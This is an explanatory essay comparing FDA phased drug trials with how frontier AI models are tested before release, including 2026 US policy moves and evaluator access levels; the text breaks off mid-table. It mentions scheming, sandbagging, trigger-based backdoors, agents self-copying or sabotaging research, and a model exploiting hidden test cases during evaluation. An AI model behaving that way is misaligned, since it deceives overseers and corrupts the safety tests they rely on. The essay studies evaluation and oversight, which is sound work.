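# What phased drug trials teach about giving AI evaluators access before release

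## How drugs and AI models are tested before release

Before a company can sell a new medicine in the United States, it must test the drug on people in a series of trials, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal regulator, must agree that the results show the drug is safe and effective. The process is looser for frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day. The developer (the company that builds the model) tests it, usually invites a few outside organisations to test it too, publishes a summary and decides for itself whether to release the model. Writers on AI policy often cite the FDA as an example to follow, and some want a similar approval process for AI. *Safe before sale* (2023), a discussion paper from the Ada Lovelace Institute in Britain, recommended one.

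### The vocabulary of a drug trial

Every drug trial has a sponsor, the person or body that starts the trial and takes responsibility for it. The federal definition, which Penn State quotes in its guidance for researchers, allows the sponsor to be an individual, a government agency or a university, but for a new drug the sponsor is normally the company that hopes to sell it. The sponsor usually leaves treatment to investigators, most of them doctors at hospitals and clinics, who follow a written plan called the protocol.

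Suppose two hundred patients take a blood pressure drug for three months and their readings fall. This is weak evidence that the drug works, because people tend to join such a trial when their readings are unusually high, and many of those readings would have fallen without it. Researchers therefore use a control group of similar patients who, over the same period, get a placebo (a dummy pill), no treatment, a different dose or an established drug. If pressure falls by 14 points in the drug group and by 9 in the placebo group, the drug's estimated effect is 5 points. According to FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), the major purpose of a control group is to separate the drug's effects from those of the disease's natural course, people's expectations or other treatment.

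Doctors who are free to choose which patients get the drug tend to pick the healthier ones. Randomisation leaves the choice to chance, which tends to even out the groups, even on characteristics that nobody thought to measure. Post-war Britain could not afford enough of the antibiotic streptomycin for its tuberculosis patients, as Junod recounts in *FDA and Clinical Drug Trials*, and the shortage gave the statistician A. Bradford Hill a justification for assigning patients at random. His results, published in 1948, showed conclusively that the drug worked. In 1951, one expert estimated that 45% of clinical trials still had no control group.

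Blinding means hiding which treatment each patient is getting. In a double-blind trial, neither the patients nor the researchers know. A patient who knows she is on the new drug may report feeling better because she expects to. A doctor who knows may look harder for side effects, try harder to recover missing data, or find a reason to exclude a patient whose results are inconvenient from the analysis.

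An endpoint is an outcome that a trial measures. For a blood-pressure drug, it could be the change in pressure after twelve weeks or the number of strokes over four years, and the drug may improve one without improving the other. Sponsors therefore name a primary endpoint, which FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* describes as the basis for concluding that the study met its objectives.

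### One drug, from the laboratory to the pharmacy

The sponsor of the imaginary blood-pressure drug tests it first in laboratory dishes and then in animals. These studies can show that a dose poisons rats, but not how the drug will behave in a human body, so the sponsor asks the FDA for permission to begin human trials. Its Investigational New Drug (IND) application contains the animal results, manufacturing details and protocols for the planned trials. The FDA has 30 days to review it, according to *Step 3*, the agency's public guide to clinical research.

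Phase 1 is the first time a drug is tested in people. It usually involves 20 to 80 participants, most often healthy volunteers, although cancer drugs are tested in patients who have that cancer. Over several months, researchers raise the dose and track how the body absorbs and breaks down the drug, and the dose at which side effects appear. Early signs that the drug works are welcome, but finding them is not the purpose of this phase.

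In Phase 2, up to several hundred people with high blood pressure take the drug for a few months to two years. *Phases of an investigation*, the federal regulation that defines the phases in the eCFR (the government's online edition of its regulations), says Phase 2 is meant to evaluate the drug's effectiveness and find its common short-term side effects. But the FDA guide warns that studies of this size are too small to show whether the drug will help patients. The sponsor uses the results to design Phase 3.

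Phase 3 takes 300 to 3,000 patients and one to four years. The sponsor has to demonstrate a benefit in this phase. Phase 3 also supplies most of the safety data, because larger trials are more likely to reveal rare harms. Suppose that one in every 1,000 people who take the drug suffers liver damage. The chance of seeing at least one case among *n* people is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, or about 8% for 80 people, 26% for 300 and 95% for 3,000. Even a trial that gave the drug to all 3,000 patients, with no control group, would miss a harm that affects one person in 10,000 about three times in four.

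The phases generally run in sequence, though the regulation lets them overlap. By the FDA's figures, about 70% of drugs move on from Phase 1, 33% from Phase 2 and 25 to 30% from Phase 3, so about six or seven of every hundred drugs that start Phase 1 get through all three.

If the blood-pressure drug is one of the six or seven, its sponsor files a New Drug Application, which must include reports on all its studies. Once the application is complete, the FDA's reviewers have six to ten months to assess it. FDA's *Step 4* describes how each specialist reviews his or her own part while inspectors visit trial sites to look for fabricated, manipulated or missing data. A senior official then decides. For decades the agency generally expected two convincing trials. In February 2026 the default became one well-controlled trial with confirmatory evidence, as Al-Faruque reported in *Experts react to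 FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (2026). Former senior FDA officials had concerns about how the agency developed and announced the policy.

The FDA keeps monitoring drugs after approval because, as it acknowledges in *Step 5*, nobody can know everything about a drug's safety when it goes on sale. Manufacturers, health workers and patients can report problems through the MedWatch programme. A second programme, Sentinel, searches health records and insurance claims for problems that no one has reported. If a problem turns up, the FDA can change the dosage instructions, add warnings or take stronger action.

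### The disasters behind the drug laws

Congress built this system in two main steps, each after a catastrophe. Under a 1906 law, a company could sell a new medicine without checking whether it was poisonous. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee dissolved sulfanilamide, a treatment for streptococcal infections, in diethylene glycol, a chemical relative of antifreeze. Ballentine writes in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (1981) that the company's laboratory checked the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance, and the company then sent out 633 shipments. The mixture killed 107 people, many of them children, according to the FDA's *Milestones in U.S. Food and Drug Law*. The FDA had grounds to seize the stock only because the label read "elixir", which implied alcohol, and the product contained none. The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 required companies to submit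 evidence of safety before selling a new drug, but approval was automatic if the FDA raised no objection within 60 days.

The standard of evidence stayed low. Junod quotes a former FDA chief counsel who recalled companies giving samples to doctors and getting back letters saying, in effect, that eight patients had taken the drug and "all got along fine". Thalidomide, a sedative that pregnant women took for morning sickness, then caused more than ten thousand birth defects worldwide, according to Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, had refused to approve it because the safety data were thin, but the company that wanted to sell it had already supplied it to about 1,200 American doctors. FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* links the drug to 17 births of deformed infants in the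 United States. Congress unanimously passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments in 1962. They required proof that a drug works as well as proof that it is safe, and the proof had to come from "adequate and well-controlled" studies whose subjects had given informed consent. They also reversed the default, so that no new drug could be sold until the FDA approved it. Regulations issued in 1963 set out the trial phases.

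### One AI model, from training to release

Developers first train a frontier model to predict text and other data by adjusting its parameters, a very large set of numbers. They then train it further to follow instructions, carry out tasks and decline harmful requests. During training they save intermediate versions, called checkpoints, and testing can start on these before the final model exists.

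An AI developer's own staff do most of the testing, under a policy the company wrote itself. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, defines levels of capability in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. A model that reaches the "High" level needs stronger safeguards before release.

AI models also undergo external tests. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes these in unusual detail, though it is the company's own account. In the most independent kind, an outside team applies its own methods to an early checkpoint. Before GPT-5's release, such teams examined, among other things, how long the model could work on its own, whether it would deceive its overseers, whether it could plan laboratory work and how well it could attack computer systems.

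Sometimes outsiders review the developer's experiment instead of running their own. Anyone can download and retrain the parameters of OpenAI's gpt-oss model, and a malicious user might make it dangerous. OpenAI therefore tried to do this itself, in biology and cybersecurity, and showed its methods and results to external reviewers over several weeks. It changed the final procedure in response to some of their comments and published its reasons for rejecting the others. OpenAI defends this arrangement by arguing that few organisations outside the large developers have the computing infrastructure and expertise to repeat such work.

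OpenAI also brings in specialists to try a model in their own field. For GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, a panel worked through biological scenarios they had devised and scored how much the model's guidance would help a novice compared with someone like themselves. No novices took part, which is sensible given the subject, but relying on expert opinion limits how much can be concluded from the scores.

The results go into a system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's tests and safeguards at release. A typical card describes the internal tests, summarises the external ones and explains why the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable. Some evaluators also publish longer reports of their own alongside it. The developer then releases the model to its subscribers, to other businesses or, with a model like gpt-oss, to anyone who wants to download it.

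### The outside evaluators and what they measure

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer over many steps. It has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Its early work focused mainly on what agents can do, but it has more recently also studied whether they might take actions that no human intended and whether anyone would catch them. Apollo Research, a London organisation, is best known for testing models for scheming, in which a model pursues its own aim and hides this from the people in charge of it. Smaller specialists each cover a single field, such as SecureBio in biology and Irregular in cybersecurity.

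Governments also evaluate models, and the British government's UK AI Security Institute tests those of several developers. Its American counterpart is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI now seems to be called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. In November 2026, PBS News reported in *AP sources* (2026) that the White House had recently asked CAISSI officials to report informally to one of its own offices, which raised concerns about the centre's independence.

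Much of the work of all these bodies is dangerous-capability testing, which measures how far a model can get towards causing a particular kind of harm when a competent person is trying to make it do so. For example, testers might check whether the model can break into a computer network or help an amateur with the difficult steps of growing a virus. These tests don't measure how the model treats ordinary users or whether its safeguards hold. Testers often want a "helpful-only" version, which answers any request, because they can't tell from a refusal what the model knows. They also give the model tools and spend time finding the prompts that work best. This effort is called elicitation, and if it is done poorly, the model will look safer than it is. A model will also look safer than it is if it detects the test and deliberately does badly, which is called sandbagging.

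METR's time horizon, one of the measurements that outsiders made on GPT-5, shows how such a test produces a number. It covers general ability to work alone, which matters for many kinds of harm, and not any single weapon or attack. Skilled people first complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and METR records how long each one takes them. The model then attempts the same tasks. It usually fails more often as the human time gets longer, so METR fits a curve of roughly this form:

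P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, β sets how steeply success falls off, and *h* is the horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives one half, so a model with a four-hour horizon has an even chance at a task that would take a skilled person four hours. The four hours are the person's working time, not the model's, and the horizon does not measure how the model would do on tasks unlike those in the set.

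### The two systems side by side

American federal law does not require any of these tests. On 29 September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, 2026). The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have since agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, and lists SpaceX in place of xAI.

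California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, publish a report with each new frontier model and notify the state of critical safety incidents. The European Union's AI Act requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and report serious incidents. Neither law requires a regulator's approval before release.

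| Part of the drug system | Nearest AI counterpart | Legal status of the counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal tests | The developer's internal tests | Required by law in the EU for the most capable models; voluntary under US federal law |
| FDA permission to start human trials | None | Absent |
| Protocol and primary endpoint | Capability thresholds in the developer's safety framework | Required by law in California, but the developer chooses the thresholds |
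| Control group, randomisation and blinding | Comparison with earlier models, or with people working without the model | Voluntary |
| Trials run by outside investigators | Tests by external evaluators | Voluntary |
| FDA review and approval | The developer's own decision to release | Outside approval is absent |
| Drug label | System card | Required by law in California in a basic form; further detail is voluntary |
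| Safety reporting after approval | Incident reports | Required by law in California and the EU for serious incidents |

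## Permission in stages, and who can refuse it

### The gate before the first dose

Federal law forbids shipping an unapproved drug across state lines. A sponsor requests an exemption for a trial by filing an Investigational New Drug application, and the exemption takes effect if the FDA does not object within 30 days. The FDA's silence also counted as approval to sell a drug until Congress changed the law in 1962.

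The FDA objects by imposing a clinical hold, an order that delays a planned trial or suspends one under way. Its regulations allow a hold on a Phase 1 trial only if participants would face an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury, if the investigators aren't qualified, if the briefing document for investigators is misleading or seriously incomplete, or if the application contains too little information to judge the risk. The agency can hold a Phase 2 or 3 trial for any of these reasons, or because the design is plainly too weak to meet the trial's objectives. During a full hold, the sponsor cannot recruit anyone new, and patients on the drug have to stop taking it unless the FDA lets them continue. The agency has 30 days to explain the hold in writing. Once the sponsor has answered every point, the agency has another 30 days to reply.

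A drug's sponsor adds the protocol for each new trial to the same application, and can start the trial without a new permit once the FDA has the protocol and an institutional review board (an ethics committee, often at the hospital) has approved it. Sponsors usually meet the FDA at the end of Phase 2 to discuss the design of Phase 3, because they could otherwise spend years on a trial that the agency won't accept. Sponsors give the drug to more people in steps because the results of earlier trials have to support each new protocol, and the FDA can put a trial on hold if they don't.

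Most drugs never reach the last step. The FDA's progression rates imply that of every 100 drugs entering Phase 1, about 30 drop out in that phase, 47 in Phase 2 and 16 or 17 in Phase 3. Phase 2, where sponsors first look hard for a benefit, removes about as many as the other two phases together. The FDA refuses few of these drugs. Usually the sponsor gives up because of disappointing results or the cost of the next trial.

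The FDA can still refuse to approve the few drugs that remain. If it does, it sends the sponsor a "complete response letter" listing what is wrong, and the sponsor can supply more evidence or withdraw. In February 2026, the agency switched from expecting two convincing trials by default to expecting one, with confirmatory evidence. This changed how it expects sponsors to meet the legal standard, but not the standard itself. IntuitionLabs (2026), a software vendor that follows the agency, described the new default as still provisional.

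### What would Phase 1 be for a model?

The FDA has a veto throughout the period when people are taking an unproven drug, and it decides at the end whether the drug can be sold. Proposals for an "FDA for AI" often copy only that final decision. In January 2025, METR argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that testing before release suits products that mainly endanger the customer, such as cars, toys and medical devices. A powerful model can harm the public while it is still inside the company. Thieves may steal its parameters, or an employee may misuse it when nobody outside knows it exists. The model, working as an agent, may also pursue a goal nobody gave it, sabotage the company's research or copy itself to outside computers. A test just before release comes too late to protect against these risks if staff have already been using the model for months.

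METR thought pre-release tests were probably necessary, but it also wanted developers, at a minimum, to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), and its allies took up this demand in September 2026, after a summer of incidents involving AI agents. They wrote to the Senate's leaders asking for more examination of models before companies deploy them "both internally and externally".

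The equivalent of the first human dose is probably the first time staff let the model act on real systems. Until then, the developer runs checkpoints in a sealed-off environment to see what they can do, which is something like laboratory and animal work. Afterwards, a mistake can have real consequences. The dose in this analogy is the amount of freedom the model gets: how many copies run at once, how long they work before anyone checks, and whether they can reach the internet or change code that the company depends on. A cautious developer would raise it gradually, as Phase 1 researchers do.

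Drug trials differ from AI evaluations in who bears the risk. Phase 1 volunteers have agreed to take the drug, and its toxic effects are confined to them, but a runaway agent can attack the computers of people who never agreed to take part. Drugs are also safer to store. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) points out that failed drugs sit on the shelf with little risk that anyone will seize and repurpose them, whereas someone can steal a model that its developer never released. The paper asks whether a regulator should have to approve large training runs as well. METR's own comparison was with dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, which need strict security long before deployment. For theft, that seems a better comparison than the drug trial.

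Applying the 30-day wait to every checkpoint would be awkward, because a developer saves many in one training run and staff may try several. But an Investigational New Drug application covers a whole programme of trials, and a developer could likewise file once for a model. The filing would describe how the developer planned to widen internal use and which results would make it stop, and a regulator would have time to object before each step.

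AI companies have started inviting outsiders to examine their internal use of AI. According to METR, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents, and a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research later did the same at OpenAI. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities. The testers could report the vulnerabilities, but they could not stop either company from using its agents before it fixed them.

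### The gates that Washington improvised in 2026

The US government began to refuse permission in 2026, though Congress had not set up an approval process. On 6 May, Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said the White House was considering an executive order on new models so that they would be "released to the wild after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026).

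The draft order was much weaker than that. *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026) describes a leaked text under which developers would volunteer their models for government testing before launch. One clause ruled out reading the order as creating mandatory licensing. President Trump postponed the signing anyway, saying it "could have been a blocker". According to NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026), he signed an order on 2 June, and David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, stressed that it "expressly forbids" a new licensing scheme.

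Ten days later the Commerce Department told Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The department used national security export controls, according to Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026). The company shut off both models for every customer to be sure of complying, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

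This is the closest AI has come to a clinical hold, but it came after release and under powers Congress wrote for another purpose. The government did not publish the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). The FDA has traditionally kept its holds confidential too, but a sponsor on hold can look up the permitted grounds and knows how long the agency has to answer.

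On 26 June OpenAI previewed the GPT-5.6 model family to about 20 organisations. *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the government had approved each one individually. Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy, had raised concerns. According to TechSpot (2026), officials wanted intelligence agencies to have time to find threats before hostile users got the model. OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it planned a general release within weeks. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that the company also said it did not want government-controlled access to become usual. Also on 26 June, the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to roughly 100 companies and federal agencies, and Fable 5 returned to customers a few days later.

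Within a month of an order that ruled out licensing, officials were approving one company's customers case by case. Sacks was right about the text of the order, but OpenAI could hardly have treated the request as optional two weeks after the government forced a competitor's models offline.

A limited preview is a bit like an early trial phase, since a few users get the product first and more get it later, but it is a much weaker test. Nobody announced what the GPT-5.6 preview would measure or which result would have delayed the general release. The selection of users was also a problem. OpenAI called them "trusted partners" in a statement quoted in Constellation Research's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 in limited preview*. Phase 1 volunteers are exposed to the risk researchers want to study, so what happens to them is evidence about it. Trusted partners are the people least likely to misuse a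 model, so a month without incidents among them is weak evidence of what criminals would do with it. The preview did give the intelligence agencies and defenders time to prepare, which may have been its purpose.

Görgen thinks the comparison with the FDA obscures who was in charge. The FDA is a civilian agency that takes public comment on its rules, publishes its evaluations and has to defend its decisions in court. The draft order gave classified testing to the National Security Agency, whose job is to protect the United States and which works in secret by default. Anthropic has asked for something closer to the FDA. According to a statement in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), the company supports giving the government power to block unsafe deployments, as long as the process is statutory, transparent, fair and "grounded in technical facts".

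Developers can also refuse their own models, as OpenAI did in September when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

### The bills before Congress

Congress has been moving towards a law that would let the government block unsafe AI models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would have done this and also overridden state AI laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals that existed by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

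| Proposal | Who tests the model | Where the gate stands |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Independent verification organisations | Approval required before release |
| FRONTIER Act, revised (Rep. Lori Trahan) | Independent verification organisations | Government may block a dangerous model, but sets no binding safety standards |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft (Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | Government evaluators placed inside the companies | Tests before internal or external deployment; the Commerce Secretary may block release |

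The MONITOR Act, which Schiff introduced on 3 December, is the purest approval scheme of the three. It includes an equivalent of the final decision on whether a drug can be sold, but not of the earlier permission to start trials, so a developer could use a new model internally for as long as it liked before asking anyone.

The SAFE AI Act comes closer to what METR wanted. It would also let the government regulate a developer's internal work by limiting how fast its models gain capabilities and requiring a specified level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research. The Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to order a halt, but most other measures would take 18 months to start. The Act is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor.

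The U.S. House's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) is the loosest, but its original July version defined catastrophic risk broadly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model would contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. That definition would cover a stolen model or a runaway internal agent as well as a released product.

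### Why a veto changes what companies do

Carpenter and Ezell use the term "approval regulation" only for systems in which the regulator both requires tests and uses the results to decide whether the company may proceed. They argue that the requirement and the veto strengthen each other. The regulator can insist on a proper test because the company needs the result to win approval. The company also does more testing than it otherwise would, because the regulator's standard of proof is likely to be higher than its own. And since a drug company earns most from its newest products, even a rich one has to stay on good terms with the agency that will judge its next drug.

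This leverage weakens after approval. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of the drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, whose sponsors had committed to 85 follow-up studies. Five years later, the sponsors had fulfilled 26 of those commitments. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) also concludes that approval before sale is potentially the most powerful point to intervene, because companies have the most reason to comply then. Fines are less effective because large technology firms can treat them as a budget item.

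AI Now takes no position on whether the United States needs a new AI agency, but it argues that requiring approval before sale produces evidence about products, a benefit largely separate from blocking bad ones. Amy Kapczynski, one of its advisers, has observed that nobody knew much about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. On this view, good evidence about AI models is lacking partly because developers don't have to produce it in order to sell.

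The Ada Lovelace Institute, which drew on interviews with 20 experts, goes further and recommends requiring approval for the general-purpose model itself. Developers would bear the burden of proof, and would have to include third-party audits in their applications and notify the regulator before large training runs. AI Now would rather apply FDA-style rules to particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, because a regulator can then say what the product is for and check whether it works. It doubts that anyone could list the underlying model's possible harms in advance.

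Which of them is right depends mostly on the harm. A bad hiring tool does its damage when it is used for hiring, so an approval requirement for hiring tools would catch it. Someone who wants help growing a virus will ask the general model directly, so an approval requirement has to apply to that model to stop him.

### Three things that drug regulators can take for granted

Carpenter and Ezell are sympathetic to approval regulation but doubt that AI is ready for it. They argue that approval regulation works for drugs because the regulator can define the product, measure how it might hurt people and catch anyone who evades the approval process.

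Every pill of a drug is the same, so doctors can pool the experience of thousands of patients. An AI model keeps changing. Its developer retrains it, and customers adjust it further or connect it to new tools, any of which may alter the risk. Drug law partly addresses this problem by requiring a sponsor that makes a major change to an approved drug, or to its manufacturing, to go back to the FDA. An AI law could do the same for a developer's major updates. Deciding whom to regulate is easier. *Congress moves at tech pace* explains that the July version of the FRONTIER Act counted anyone who trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations as a frontier developer. Neither rule helps much once a model's parameters are public, because anyone can then change the model and no single company is responsible for seeking approval.

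Danger is harder to measure in an AI model than in a drug. Researchers have studied liver damage from drugs for decades, and know what to look for and how often to expect it. AI evaluators still disagree about how to score their tests. When METR measured how long a task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete on its own, the model kept finding shortcuts, such as hidden test cases, instead of solving the problem. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* gives the result as 11.3 hours if the shortcuts count as failures and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. A regulator with a limit of 40 hours could have approved or refused the same model, depending on the scoring rule. Tests also tend to cover dangers that somebody has already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell recall that regulators' stress tests of financial firms before 2008 didn't include a bad enough fall in house prices.

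Kapczynski's point is a fair reply, since the FDA's methods developed alongside its powers. But that took most of a century, and Carpenter and Ezell concede that learning by experience is a poor plan if the first bad experience is a catastrophe. The FDA can also put a trial on hold just because it has too little information to judge the risk. An AI regulator with that power could refuse permission without a good measurement, but it would struggle to grant it. If the science stayed poor, the regulator would have to block every model or approve models it couldn't properly assess.

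Drug regulators get a great deal of help in catching companies that evade the rules. Doctors prescribe, insurers decide what to pay for, and a company can't easily run a secret Phase 1 trial because it needs clinics and volunteers. An AI developer needs only its own staff and computers. Carpenter and Ezell see some hope because frontier training runs are so big that the owners of large data centres could notice and report them, and because few companies can afford them. They worry about laboratories moving to countries with weaker rules, though they note that European drug regulation, once looser than America's, became stricter over time.

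The earlier gate METR argues for is harder to enforce, because outsiders can easily see a public release but not internal use. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies, which is expensive, but it is hard to think of a cheaper method that would work.

### Delay, incumbents and free speech

Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, whom AI Now quotes, call licensing a "recipe for technological stagnation". In May, Sacks expected Chinese and other models to gain advanced cyberattack skills within six months, and he wanted the government to harden American systems instead of constraining American companies. An FDA review of six to ten months would have used up all of that time.

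A gate doesn't have to be that slow, however. Carpenter and Ezell note that the main cost of approval is the experiments, not the agency's decision, and experiments on software don't have to wait for a disease to run its course. OpenAI spent "multiple weeks" attacking GPT-5.6's safeguards before the preview, then agreed to wait some weeks more at the government's request. A 30-day window in which silence counts as approval might have taken little longer. Staged permission could also give defenders early access to a model, as happened with Mythos 5.

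Such a window is only useful if someone competent reads the application in time. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants an AI regulator to have funding comparable to that of other safety regulators, and gives Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, with more than 1,000 staff, as an example. If the regulator had far fewer staff, its failure to object would mean only that nobody had reviewed the application.

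Regulation may favor incumbents because large companies can afford to comply and small ones can't. AI Now agrees that drug regulation has hindered competition. The usual reply is to exempt small firms. The Ada Lovelace Institute suggests lighter rules for companies with fewer users, and the July FRONTIER Act reserved its heavier duties, including an annual audit, for developers with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. Such exemptions address the cost of compliance, but a small firm can take an existing model and make it more dangerous for far less than $1 billion. The number of users is a poor guide too, since one user may be enough to cause harm. It would be better to base exemptions on what the model can do, but that brings back the problem of measurement. Carpenter and Ezell's analysis also raises the uncomfortable possibility that approval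 works best in an industry with few firms, because a regulator can monitor them all.

The last objection is constitutional. American courts are especially hostile to prior restraint, in which the government stops someone from publishing instead of punishing them afterwards. If a model's code or output counts as speech, requiring a licence to release it could look like prior restraint. AI Now notes that the FDA's rules take effect when a company markets a drug, and suggests that a restriction on sales might survive a First Amendment challenge more easily than one on marketing. That would help with a model that customers pay to use on the developer's computers. It would help much less with a model whose parameters the developer gives away, because releasing that model means publishing it. A rule about internal use may be easier to defend than a rule about either kind of release, since a company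 running thousands of agents on its own servers is not publishing anything.

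## What evaluators are allowed to see, and for how long

### What the FDA receives

The sponsor of a new drug has to show the FDA almost everything. Its application contains the full protocol of each trial, with every later change, and the results for each patient as well as the averages. If a patient died during a trial, or dropped out because of an adverse event (any harm that occurs during or after use of the drug), the sponsor must also send the forms on which the trial's doctors recorded that patient's case.

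With patient-level data, the agency's statisticians can redo the sponsor's analysis or try a different one. In the imaginary blood-pressure trial, pressure fell by an average of 14 points on the drug and 9 on placebo. Suppose the sponsor averaged only the patients who finished, and 20 of the 100 people on the drug had quit because it made them dizzy. If those 20 people's pressure didn't fall, the average for the whole drug group is 11.2 points, and the benefit shrinks from 5 points to 2.2 (assuming nobody left the placebo group). A reviewer who had only the sponsor's summary couldn't work this out.

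The application also describes how the company makes the drug, down to the records of particular batches. FDA inspectors can visit the factory and the hospitals that ran the trials and copy their records. If the company keeps the inspectors out, the agency can reject the application. Reviewers have six to ten months to do all this. They see many trade secrets, and federal law makes it a crime for them to disclose any.

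The FDA rarely runs its own drug trials and instead checks the sponsor's experiments. External evaluators of AI models are in nearly the opposite position. They can run their own experiments on the model, but they usually see little of the developer's data, have no right to enter its offices and have to finish within days or weeks.

### Access to the model, to information and to time

An evaluator who reports having had "access" to a model may have spent a week sending it questions or a month examining its internal workings. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) try to make the word more precise in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* by asking how far the evaluator can get into the model, what the developer tells the evaluator about it, and how much time the evaluator has.

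With black-box access, the evaluator sends the model prompts and reads its responses. Better versions also include the chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts), a helpful-only model and a way to switch off the filters that block dangerous prompts and answers. Even so, nobody can try every prompt. A model may have a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger, and an evaluator who doesn't know the trigger will probably miss it.

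Grey-box access adds a partial view of the inside. A language model writes by giving every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a probability and then picking one. A black-box tester sees only the pick, while a grey-box tester can also see the probabilities, usually as logarithms. Suppose a model gives one particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries. A tester who asks 1,000 times has a 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ chance of seeing it, or about 10%, though a million users asking the same question would get it about 100 times. With the log-probabilities, the tester can write the answer out and calculate how likely the model is to produce it:

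log P(answer) = Σ log P(tokenᵢ | prompt and earlier tokens)

This takes no repeated sampling, but it works only for an answer that the tester has thought to write down.

Grey-box access also lets evaluators fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on examples they choose. Safety training may have taught the model to withhold knowledge without removing it. Fine-tuning can bring that knowledge back out, so it gives a better estimate of the most the model could do for someone who got past its safeguards.

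White-box access lets an evaluator inspect all of a model's internal computation, including its activations (the numbers its layers produce as it works on a prompt) and its gradients (which show how small changes would affect its output). The evaluator can look for an internal pattern that accompanies lying, or alter the activations and see what the model does. Charnock and colleagues cite experiments on openly available models in which such methods uncovered harmful behaviour that ordinary testing had missed. As of January 2026, they knew of no external evaluator that had tried full white-box access on a closed commercial model.

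The developer can also tell evaluators what went into the training data, which tools and instructions the released model will have, how its safeguards work, and how the model did in the company's own tests. The least it can share about those tests is whether their results contradict the evaluators' findings. OpenAI once assured METR that they didn't. A developer can go further by describing its methods and margins of error, and further still by handing over full reports and transcripts. Transcripts are the nearest thing AI has to patient-level data. Evaluators can use them to tell whether a model failed a task because it lacked the ability or because the company's testers did a poor job, and whether the company reported only the results it got with the safeguards switched on.

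Time limits what an evaluator can do with its access. In one to three weeks, it can run tests it already has and find obvious problems. It usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones to an unfamiliar model or repeat the ones that broke. A longer window delays release and gives the developer more time to change the model, so the version the evaluator tested may not be quite the one the public gets.

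Charnock and colleagues combine the three into access levels, AL1 to AL3. Each level includes everything in the one before it.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | What an evaluator can now find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, with chain of thought, checkpoints, a helpful-only version and filters that switch off | Topics in the training data, the released model's instructions and tools, statements about internal tests, details of safeguards | At least 20 business days | Obvious vulnerabilities; whether the model can't do something or won't |
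| AL2 | Adds fine-tuning, log-probabilities, control over how the model picks tokens, and the filters' responses | Adds the methods behind internal tests and the settings of the model's tools | At least 20 business days | Rare answers, suppressed abilities, weak points in the safeguards |
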